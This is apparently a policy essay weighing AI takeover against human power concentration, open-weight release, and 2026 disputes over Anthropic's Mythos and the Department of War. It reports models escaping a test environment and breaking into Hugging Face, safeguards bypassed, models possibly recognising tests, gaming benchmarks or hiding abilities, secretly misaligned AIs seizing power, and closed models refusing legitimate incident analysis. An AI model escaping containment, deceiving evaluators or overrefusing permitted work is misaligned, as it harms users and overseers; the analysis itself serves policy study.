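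Under extreme power concentration, humans would still be in charge, but that might be little comfort to most of them. Unchecked power might attract cruel people or corrupt decent ones. 80,000 Hours gives the Khmer Rouge as an example, who murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979.

Such a regime could also last much longer than past dictatorships. Strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting. AI systems could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator died. If one regime controlled the whole world, no foreign rival could threaten it.

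80,000 Hours sets out why some people think rule by a few could be tolerable, though it doesn't find their reasons particularly compelling. AI might create so much wealth that everyone could live better than the richest people do today, if the rulers allowed it. Autocrats often repress people to protect their position, so rulers who could never lose power would have less reason to. The rulers might also be decent people, who perhaps took power reluctantly to stop others from racing to build unsafe AI.

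One commenter who shares this view argues that welfare would become so cheap that even slightly altruistic rulers would give everyone on Earth a very good life. The commenter thinks the main loss would be an end to moral progress.

The replies are mostly about how much we would have to trust the rulers. Abundance would make it easier for rulers to be generous, but they might not want to be, and even secure rulers could be spiteful or fanatical. The objection to living at somebody's mercy applies even if the rulers are kind. 80,000 Hours also asks us to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians becoming permanent policy. It accepts that rulers who cared about ethics might reflect more than a divided world would, but they would draw on a narrower range of experience.

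We can work out how decent the rulers would have to be. Suppose AI takeover would destroy 90% of the value of a good future. On the original figures, centralizing is worthwhile only if takeover would be more than 2.5 times as bad as concentrated power, so concentrated power would have to destroy less than 36%. If a tyrant would also destroy 90% and a decent ruler 20%, the chance of getting a tyrant would have to be below about 23%. Someone who thinks power grabs select for ruthless people would probably put the chance higher than that.

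Davidson's view that human takeover might be worse than AI takeover also weighs against centralizing. If someone thought concentrated power was twice as bad as AI takeover, centralizing would be worthwhile to them only if the baseline risk of AI takeover were above 50%.

A more radical argument is that a human takeover could be good news if it prevented an AI takeover. One commenter on Forethought's coup report reasoned that if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover, anyone who put the risk of AI takeover above 10% should welcome a human one. This assumes that a human takeover would end the danger from AI.

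In the discussion that followed, a defender of the report questioned that assumption, arguing that people attempting a coup would have to trust their AI systems completely. Most humans would oppose the coup and so couldn't help keep the systems in check. If the systems were secretly misaligned, they could easily take power for themselves at that point. If they instead handed power to the coup's leader, alignment was probably going well, so AI takeover might have been unlikely even without the coup.

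Suppose the risk of AI takeover is 20% without a coup, and human takeover would be a tenth as bad. A coup would then reduce expected harm only if the risk of AI takeover during or after it were below about 11%. A coup attempt that relied on hastily deployed AI could easily carry a higher risk than that.

### Can tests settle the baseline?

Developers have begun to measure the risk from their current models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong capabilities that they can conceal, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. It also argues that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophe from milder misalignment. Among the limitations it lists are that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly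 with scale. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating for this danger from "very low" to "low".

METR assessed the argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as their best guess that the risk was low as of July. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report's evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

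The review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. A deeper investigation might have reached a more reassuring or more worrying conclusion.

If current models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reason for confidence will disappear as they improve. A government deciding whether to centralize needs to know about the systems of the next few years, and a low risk rating for July's models is weak evidence about later ones. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to seize control. Companies report results from alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training simply taught the models to game the tests.

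An imperfect test could still be useful. Suppose again that the baseline risk of takeover has a one in five chance of being 40% and is otherwise 2.5%, and that the government knew centralizing would cut that risk by 40%. A bad test result would then justify centralizing only if the test were right more than about 86% of the time, whichever baseline was true. Nobody has shown that today's tests are that reliable for future models.

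### Measures that reduce both dangers

Some measures avoid the trade-off. Alignment audits can catch hidden goals in a model, whether an executive planted them or they arose by accident. Tighter security inside AI companies makes it harder for anyone to tamper with training, and would also reduce the risk of theft that, in Christiano's view, gives slowing down such serious downsides. People can support these measures without agreeing on how much worse takeover would be.

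Forethought also suggests letting several developers continue but requiring a central body's approval before any of them trains a significantly more capable system. Suppose this requirement reduced takeover risk from 10% to 8% but raised concentration risk from 25% to 26%, because the body itself would have some power. This option would then be better than both original options for anyone who considered takeover between 0.5 and 4.5 times as bad as concentration. That range includes weights on both sides of 2.5, the break-even point between the original options, so people who disagreed about those options could agree on this one.

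Other measures reduce one danger but increase the other. Giving fewer people access to the most capable models protects against theft and misuse, but it could give those few people the exclusive access they would need for a coup. 80,000 Hours suggests sharing capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted bodies, such as Congress and auditors. Each additional body would make a secret power grab harder, but would also give thieves another target.

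Progress on alignment creates a similar problem. 80,000 Hours points out that people seeking power may hesitate to use AI systems that could turn on them. Making the systems reliable would remove that deterrent, so alignment research needs to come with limits on whose orders the systems will follow.

Those limits are contentious. Many researchers want AI systems to let humans correct them or shut them down, to prevent AI takeover. But preventing a coup requires a system to refuse some orders from the people in charge of it. Supporters see such refusals as an extension of training models not to help build bombs. Critics worry that a system acting on its own idea of what is legitimate could be wrong and stop people from correcting its mistake.

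An AI system could refuse to help with a coup but still accept shutdown and retraining. That would avoid most of the conflict between preventing coups and preventing AI takeover, but a determined leader could then try to retrain the system to obey. Preventing that would require other people to have a say in any retraining.

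## What would settle whether the strongest models' weights should be open?

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can supervise how other people retrain it. Anyone with the skill and the chips can make it stop refusing requests and run it in private. That would certainly help some criminals and could help a would-be dictator, but it could also help an opposition party, a newspaper or a small country that would otherwise depend on the access a few companies chose to sell.

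### The dispute of summer 2026

In July 2026, some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, more than 200 companies and other organizations signed Microsoft's open letter defending open weights, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Anthropic.

The signatories argue that open models free customers from depending on one supplier, and that the resulting competition stops the gains from AI ending up "in a few hands". They also think relying on a handful of closed models would be dangerous, because those models could fail or be compromised by an attacker without outsiders noticing. They concede that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In response, they propose giving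 defenders models as capable as the attackers'.

Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He pointed out that banning American businesses from using Chinese models wouldn't stop terrorists or criminal hackers, because the ban would mainly affect legitimate businesses. He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, at least for some uses, strengthen competition.

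Amodei also proposed keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He proposed the chip controls mainly because he fears that authoritarian governments will overtake the US.

The two sides nearly agree even on distillation. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but accept that targeted laws should deal with unlawful copying of closed models, and Amodei says he wants the same. They disagree about what to assume until there is evidence. The signatories expect openness to help defenders and safety researchers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and wants the question settled by testing before release.

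Scott Alexander, a blogger who worries about AI takeover, said he was neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published in August. He agrees with supporters that only open weights can make an AI truly its user's property, and with opponents that criminals will use them. He doubts that open release can last as models improve, but he would rather wait for that to become obvious than use political capital on a fight for a ban that he expects to lose.

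Alexander also looked for the people leading the campaign to prohibit open weights and found nobody who would admit to it. The practical choice is therefore limited to what developers should have to do before they release the strongest models' weights, and whether some of those models should stay closed.

### Weights without chips

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, unveiled its Kimi K3 model on 17 July and stopped accepting new subscribers three days later because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026) explains in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that publishing the weights would let other organizations run the model on their own hardware. Open weights are most useful to people who already have chips, which are unevenly distributed. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone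 to the United States and about 10% to China.

The need for computing power limits how much power open weights can distribute. If a leading company that can run a million copies of its best model publishes the weights, a competitor with 1% as many chips can run 10,000 copies. Each copy is as capable as the leader's, but the leader can still run a hundred times as many. Amodei made a similar point in August, saying that open models only partly address the concentration of economic power because people still need computing power to train and run them (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*).

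How much this matters depends on what kind of check on power people want. Competing with the leader in AI research, manufacturing or war takes enormous numbers of copies, but oversight may take far fewer. A court examining a government's AI-written legal case, or an auditor looking for a hidden loyalty in an AI, might need only a few dozen copies of a good model. Open weights would therefore do more to counter exclusive access to strong AI than to counter an overwhelming advantage in AI labour.

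Small budgets also go further each year. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year. But the leader would still have an advantage in numbers.

Someone who supports openness mainly as a check on power could end up opposing it if that check requires a huge number of chips. Releasing weights would then achieve little of what they want, while criminals who need to run only a few copies could still use them. Such a person should care more about who gets computing power. The letter's signatories ask policymakers to widen access to it for startups and researchers. Some signatories would also gain directly from open models, since Nvidia and AMD sell chips and Amazon and CoreWeave rent them out.

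### Attackers and defenders

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face first tried to use Anthropic's models to investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then used a version of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which helped reveal how the OpenAI models had got in.

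By mid-August, Z.ai's models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, according to company figures in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Open models help attackers too. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six recent versions, for about $1,000 of computing each.

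Attackers have the advantage in that interval because they need only one working attack, while defenders have to deliver the repair to everybody. But software makers can shorten the interval, so whether open models favour attackers in cybersecurity depends partly on how quickly companies ship updates, and that speed could change within a year or two.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, has begun to reconsider their cyber risk in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026). He describes "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, as the point when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. He suspects that defenders have brought in more people to repair the internet, and he takes reports of overstretched emergency teams as a sign that the system is working.

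The defensive case for open weights requires that open models help defenders more than restricted access to closed models would. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave its Mythos model only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. If programmes like this reached most of the people who protect important systems, publishing weights would add little to defence. But Hugging Face's experience suggests that closed models can fail defenders who need help urgently. Researchers could investigate this fairly quickly by asking security teams which models refuse their requests and how often.

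Biology may be different. Amodei worries that capable models could help people weaponize dangerous viruses quickly, while defending against them would take years even in the best case. Giving hospitals the same model wouldn't close that gap, because defending against a pandemic requires trials, factories and distribution as well as knowledge.

Existing open models have weak safeguards against biological misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and that the model refused none of them. The US standards agency NIST found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of American models. Neither result shows how much the model would help someone trying to make a weapon.

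If Amodei is right, there is a strong case for keeping dangerous biological abilities out of open models even if openness helps defenders in cybersecurity. Developers can't publish weights for defenders only, but they can try to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. According to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, Moonshot tried this by cutting hacking data before releasing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, calls Moonshot unusually frank in its account of measuring and reducing the model's ability to write working attacks.

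The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on simulated networks, and the results were not very reassuring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the model level with a closed Anthropic model from June. Moonshot may still have reduced the model's narrower skill of writing exploits. Virology might be easier to leave out of a model, since most customers would hardly miss it.

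Amodei's proposed tests would show what a model can do, but they couldn't fully settle who benefits. A model with a given hacking score could benefit a country that repairs its software within days and harm one that takes months.

### How much does a lag of months matter?

Open models can limit a leader's power only if they are reasonably close in ability to the leader's own models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached the best open model's score on a general index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by this measure, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

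Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average at four months between January and May 2026. For hacking, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a larger gap in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had estimated four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

The measured lag also depends on the test. An older comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found lags of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may tune open models to the public tests, which would make them look closer than they are. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released. A leader planning to seize power would have access to those unreleased models, so the lag that matters for a coup is probably longer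 than any of these figures.

A shorter lag between open models and the leader makes open models a stronger check on the leader, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare. AISI treats the lag as a warning period before anyone can use today's strongest hacking abilities without safeguards. A shorter lag therefore isn't by itself an argument for or against openness, because whether it is good news depends on whether one mainly fears exclusive access or misuse.

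Like a lead between companies, a lag in months says little about the difference in ability unless we know how fast AI is improving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail by about 4.4 months, and that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. At that rate, the closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long:

> Ratio of task lengths = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5) ≈ 1.74

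With the lag still at 4.4 months, the ratio would be about 3 if closed models improved twice as fast, and more than 250 if they improved ten times as fast. Task length is only a rough measure of ability, but the calculation shows how an intelligence explosion could make open models useless as a check even if the lag didn't grow.

At today's pace of progress, a model three or four months old is a good substitute for most commercial purposes, so customers can switch to open models if a leading company raises its prices or restricts what they can do. Someone who expects that pace to continue has reason to count open weights as a lasting check, but those who expect a sudden acceleration should rely on them much less and pay more attention to who can use the newest closed models.

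Policies that leave open weights legal can also affect the lag. Amodei says distillation brings Chinese AI to within a few months of the American frontier, even though China has far fewer chips. If governments stopped large-scale distillation and tightened chip controls, the best Chinese open models would probably fall further behind. On Raschka's figures, Ergo might then become the leading open model, with a lag of about six months instead of three. Amodei doesn't want a ban, but his measures could still weaken the competition the letter's signatories value.

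### Would governments react in time?

Alexander argues for waiting because he thinks governments hate preparing for disasters but respond forcefully, perhaps too forcefully, once one has begun. He concludes that people should save their political capital for dangers that give no early warning. He includes AI takeover among these because a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready to win.

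He expects misuse of open models to give plenty of warning. Criminals would do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would act long before hacking destroyed the internet. Biological attacks frighten him more, but most past attempts failed, and the median death toll of the non-state attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. He reasons that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective, and that an attack that killed two people instead of one would be enough for governments to ban everything.

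The strongest objection, which Alexander raises himself, is that biological attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody might attempt one between the time AI increases the danger slightly and the time it increases it enormously. If attempts happen at random, once every two years on average, and that interval lasts six months, the chance of at least one warning attempt is about 22%. If AI encouraged people to try, and attempts averaged four a year, the chance would be about 86%. Alexander expects something like the higher rate, and thinks hacking would alarm governments even if nobody attempted a biological attack.

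His argument also depends on the reaction working. A ban can stop the next release, but it can't recall weights already downloaded, as both Amodei and the letter's signatories acknowledge. Waiting is reasonable if the model that causes the first harm is only slightly dangerous and stays that way, but much less reasonable if people can keep making a released model more dangerous with further training or better tools.

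The evidence so far is mixed. Mozilla's chief technology officer wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Black October came afterwards, followed within days by a suspected theft of billions of dollars from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. That sounds like the kind of damage Alexander had in mind, although Lambert cautions that the crypto industry has been hacked so often that it is a poor guide to new harm. If investigators trace several losses on this scale to open models and governments still do nothing about those models, Alexander's argument for waiting will look weaker.

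A strong reaction could also concentrate power dangerously. If an attack led governments to ban open models in a hurry, a few companies and the officials who license them would control the remaining AI. People who value open weights as a check on power therefore have their own reason to want precautions before the first disaster. This argument follows from Alexander's prediction, though he doesn't make it himself.

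### A hundred thousand deaths a year

In June 2025, an AI safety researcher estimated the harms and benefits of open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. The researcher estimated that releasing such models would kill around 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them closed behind good safeguards. Most of that figure came from a small chance of a very deadly pandemic. Covid killed about 30 million people, and the researcher thought open models would raise the annual chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and it would take an increase of about 0.33 points to reach 100,000 from Covid-sized pandemics alone.

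If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the damage comes to $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The researcher doubted that openness would produce economic benefits that large, which made release a bad idea on ordinary cost-benefit grounds.

But the researcher also put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected open models to reduce it a little by letting people outside the companies do safety research that requires access to the weights, and by showing the public what AI can do. The hundred thousand deaths expected from a year of open release are 0.00125% of eight billion people, so lowering the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by only 0.00125 percentage points would offset them. Offsetting five years of release would require a reduction of 0.00625 points.

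The researcher concluded that release was probably beneficial overall, but did not campaign for it because the deaths were likely and the benefit uncertain. A company that imposed such harm on the world without an impartial decision would be acting aggressively. The researcher still thought that people who mainly feared takeover should not fight these releases. Companies should leave virology out of the training data, and governments should require better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

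Given this arithmetic, the estimate of 100,000 deaths barely affects the answer. If the true figure were a million, the reduction needed would still be only 0.0125 points. The answer depends mainly on whether open models reduce the risk of takeover at all, and they might increase it. The researcher mentions that open models could help outsiders make AI more capable, and a commenter suggested that a dangerous model might hide its abilities in testing, be released and then spread by itself. If release raised the risk by 0.00125 points instead, the expected number of deaths would double.

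Another commenter questioned the main benefit, having found that safety researchers had hardly used the weights of DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with much smaller ones. If that is still true, developers could provide most of the benefit to research by releasing small models, which would become dangerous later than large ones. The researcher agreed that the effect was quite uncertain but expected people to move to larger models.

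The argument doesn't carry over directly to power concentration, because better alignment doesn't prevent a coup, though the researcher notes that public awareness helps against both coups and takeover. Even so, if we counted extreme power concentration as half as bad as everyone dying, release would have to lower its chance by only 0.0025 percentage points to offset a year's deaths. But a low threshold doesn't help if we don't know whether release lowers or raises the chance, and the shortage of chips, the lag and a panicked ban could each cancel the benefit.

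Timing is a further problem, because open weights would be most useful as a check on power at about the point where the researcher would oppose releasing them. The researcher expected open release to become harmful once models could significantly accelerate AI research, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or could survive and copy themselves without human help. The ability to speed up the development of biological weapons would also strengthen the case against release. Yet a model that can accelerate AI research could give one developer a runaway lead.

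That point may be near. METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests that the best closed systems may already have passed the 1.5 mark, although METR measured overall progress on well-specified tasks, not progress in algorithms. If open models remain several months behind, they could reach the same level in 2027. The estimate of 100,000 deaths is much harder to check. Even if the annual chance of an extra pandemic were 0.33%, there would be a 99.67% chance of a year without one, so a quiet year is very little evidence that the researcher was too pessimistic.

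### Between open and closed

Developers have options between keeping weights secret and publishing them immediately. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. The choice of tier changes which of the questions above matters most.

**Delayed release** gives defenders a head start, and its benefit depends on what they can do in that time. In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards and gave selected security partners access. Two weeks is long enough to repair some software but makes almost no difference to a pandemic defence that takes years. The delay also didn't produce lasting safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work for one of Z.ai's competitors, later used simple techniques to get past them between 64% and 100% of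 the time. A longer delay would help defenders more but make the model a weaker check on the leader, so the main uncertainty would be how fast the strongest models were improving.

**Release after testing** makes the reliability of the tests more important. British and American government institutes assessed Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the model scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%. The low score is reassuring, but neither institute could have stopped Moonshot, a Chinese company, from releasing the weights if the result had been alarming.

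Tests would have to measure what a model can do after people retrain it, since removing its refusals is often easy. The results would also have to affect whether developers release the model. Amodei thinks that testing would need to be global and that China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

A compulsory test also gives power to whoever sets the pass mark. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, predicts long queues and an advantage for China, and calls frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from startups and universities. That would protect small developers, but a government could still block a strong open model because it threatened a favoured company.

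**Shared access without weights** would let courts, auditors, journalists and security teams use the strongest models on the developer's own chips, so they wouldn't need data centres and the developer could still watch for misuse. The researcher who estimated 100,000 deaths said that better access for safety researchers would greatly reduce the benefits of open weights.

Some invented numbers show how this option changes the decision. Suppose keeping a model closed leaves 25 points of harm from power concentration. Publishing the weights adds 3 points of misuse harm. It removes 4 points of concentration harm if a few copies are enough to check the leader, but only 1 if an effective check requires a huge number of chips. Shared access adds half a point of misuse harm. It removes 3 points of concentration harm if the access is dependable, but only half a point if the developer or the government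 can cut it off in a crisis.

| | A few copies are enough | Checking the leader takes huge numbers of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 25 | 25 |
| Open weights | 24 | 27 |
| Shared access that nobody can cut off | 22.5 | 22.5 |
| Shared access that someone can cut off | 25 | 25 |

If the only options are open and closed weights, the choice depends on the question about chips. If dependable shared access is also available, it is the best choice whatever the answer, and the question to investigate is whether the access would survive a crisis. If a few copies are enough, shared access is better than open weights as long as it has more than a 40% chance of being dependable.

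Kahn reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model, and that the British government then began to assess how much losing access to the best American models would harm it. Nobody could have cut Britain off from weights it had already downloaded. Because open weights can't be recalled, they are dangerous in the hands of a terrorist, but also useful against a government or company that wants to leave everyone else without strong AI.

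Governments could combine the two by requiring developers to share access to their newest models with courts, legislators and auditors, and allowing open release of older models that had passed tests for biological risk. If a leader then cut off the shared access, those institutions would still have a model a few months old. At today's rate of progress, that would be a usable fallback, provided they had kept enough chips to run it.

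## Does it matter who is likeliest to seize power?

If a government can make companies share their newest models with courts and auditors, it can probably also stop them from sharing. Whether that is reassuring depends on who one fears will seize power. 80,000 Hours noted that overseeing AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Many other policies involve the same trade-off, and it gets worse when foreign governments are considered too.

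Suppose three people each put the chance that someone seizes power at 12%. One mainly fears the leaders of an AI company, another fears a head of government backed by the security services, and the third fears a foreign authoritarian state. Each assigns 8 of the 12 percentage points to the actor they fear most and 2 to each of the others.

They agree about what three policies would do. Nationalization would cut the company risk by three quarters but double the risk from the head of government. Export controls on AI chips would cut the foreign risk by 40% and raise both domestic risks by 10%. Limits that companies place on how the government may use their models would cut the risk from the head of government by 20% and raise the foreign risk by 10%. These figures are invented, and they give the following totals:

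| Main fear | No new policy | Nationalization | Chip export controls | Company usage limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders | 12% | 8% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| Head of government | 12% | 18.5% | 12.2% | 10.6% |
| Foreign state | 12% | 12.5% | 9.2% | 12.4% |

The person who fears company leaders should choose the policy that the person who fears the head of government should most want to avoid. Even years of studying the 12% might not bring them closer to agreement.

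Learning who is likeliest to seize power can change the choice without moving the forecast, unlike the original question about a lasting lead, which moved only the forecast. Suppose a legislature thinks company leaders and the head of government are equally likely to be the main danger. Nationalization would then raise the average risk from 12% to 13.25%, so the legislature should reject it. If it learned that company leaders were the main danger, it should nationalize, which would lower the risk by 4 points. Because there is an even chance of learning this, knowing the answer would lower the risk by 2 points on average. Yet a forecaster who expected no nationalization would stay at 12% whatever the answer was. The legislature would need to be about 62% sure that company leaders were the main danger before nationalizing.

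### Which policies help against whom

In the table below, "helps" means a policy makes that actor less likely to seize power. The entry on oversight and officials comes from 80,000 Hours. Most of the others are inferences from how each policy works, and nobody has measured any of them.

| Policy | Company leaders | Head of government | Foreign authoritarian state | Same direction for all three? |
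|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government oversight of AI companies | Helps: outsiders may notice and stop a plot | Harms: officials gain leverage over the companies | Mixed: better security, but perhaps slower progress | No |
| Usage limits set by companies | Little effect: leaders can waive their own rules | Helps: officials need someone else's consent | Slight harm: the army may lose useful tools | No |
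| Nationalization | Helps: executives lose control of the models | Harms: no independent company can refuse | Unclear: the rival may speed up in response | No |
| Export controls on chips | Slight harm: fewer foreign competitors | Slight harm: officials decide who may buy | Helps: the state has less computing power | No |
| Wide access to strong models | Helps: others can compete and investigate | Helps: courts, the press and the opposition have strong AI too | Harms: the state can use the models as well | No |
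| Audits for hidden loyalties, reported to several bodies | Helps: exposes an executive's tampering | Helps: exposes an official's tampering | Helps: exposes a spy's tampering | Yes |

None of the five main policies works equally well against all three actors. Audits come closest, because hidden loyalties could serve any of them. 80,000 Hours says company leaders, foreign adversaries and parts of a government or army might use secretly loyal systems to stage a coup. But an audit can't stop a robot army that is openly loyal to a president. An auditor who answers only to the president might also keep quiet about a hidden loyalty, which is why the entry specifies several auditing bodies.

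Some of the other entries depend on the policy's details. "Government oversight" does harm in the second column if an agency under the head of government does it. If the legislature and courts did it instead, and the agency had to show them its own use of AI, oversight might help against officials too. Wide access helps a foreign state most if it includes downloadable weights. Shared access without them would help it much less, though spies might still get in.

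### A company decides who gets Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic had to decide who could use Claude Mythos Preview, a model with obvious military value. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the model had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic judged that models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. It decided not to release the model generally, and at the project's launch gave access to ten large companies, the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software.

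A plotter could turn hacking skills like these on an army's automated weapons. Anthropic restricted the model to give defenders time to repair their software before others had similar abilities. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted in June that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. The expansion added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people.

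Anthropic consulted its partners and the US government about the expansion but set the criteria itself. In April, it had suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind. It objects to the precedent, because less friendly companies could later use the same argument to control who gets AI and what answers they receive. It also argues that the focus on restricting access distracts from repairing software, which will be necessary anyway once similar models spread.

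A smaller episode somewhat supports the worry about answers. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards. When a request looked like distillation, an older model answered instead, and Anthropic did not tell users. Researchers protested, and Anthropic apologized and made the switch visible two days later. Customers could correct the company because they found out and could complain. People might not discover a subtler change that a company wanted to hide.

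The Stimson Center reports that on 12 June, Amazon told senior White House officials about a way around Fable's safeguards. The White House responded with export controls on Fable and Mythos that covered all foreign nationals. Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because complying selectively was too complicated. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* records that the company restored Mythos 5 for some US organizations after the government approved. Vetted organizations can now apply for access to the newer version.

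About nine weeks after Anthropic began choosing who could use Mythos, the government overrode it. That offers some comfort to people who mainly fear companies, but those who mainly fear officials will notice that the White House could shut down a leading company's best products at short notice, and that it did so a few months after a public quarrel with that company. The Stimson Center thinks this history raises understandable concerns that officials could use safety measures to discipline companies that don't comply. But a jailbreak in a model with strong hacking skills is also a good reason to act, so we can't tell from the timing which motive mattered.

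Anthropic's conduct is limited evidence about letting companies choose their own partners for models like Mythos. Nothing here suggests that its leaders used Mythos to seek power, and the repairs by Glasswing partners probably made it harder to seize power by hacking. But another company may build the next such model, and its leaders would be just as free to choose their partners.

### A government demand meets a company's limit

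The dispute was with the US Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives a detailed history. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

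In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He thought current AI was too unreliable to run fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards didn't exist yet, but he didn't oppose such weapons in principle. He accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

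The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the uses Anthropic feared. In Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026), he is quoted as ruling out mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The department objected to a supplier having a say in operational decisions. "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms", Parnell said, according to Common Dreams. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over the military, and said the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", should decide.

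People who fear company leaders have good reason to take that objection seriously. A company that can refuse to support unlawful surveillance can also refuse to support a legitimate operation, and voters can't remove its chief executive. The two sides also disagreed about how much control Anthropic had wanted. Emil Michael, the official who negotiated for the department, said Anthropic had told the department to call in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic said it had never sought a role in operational decisions.

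On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it didn't, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the limits. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it.

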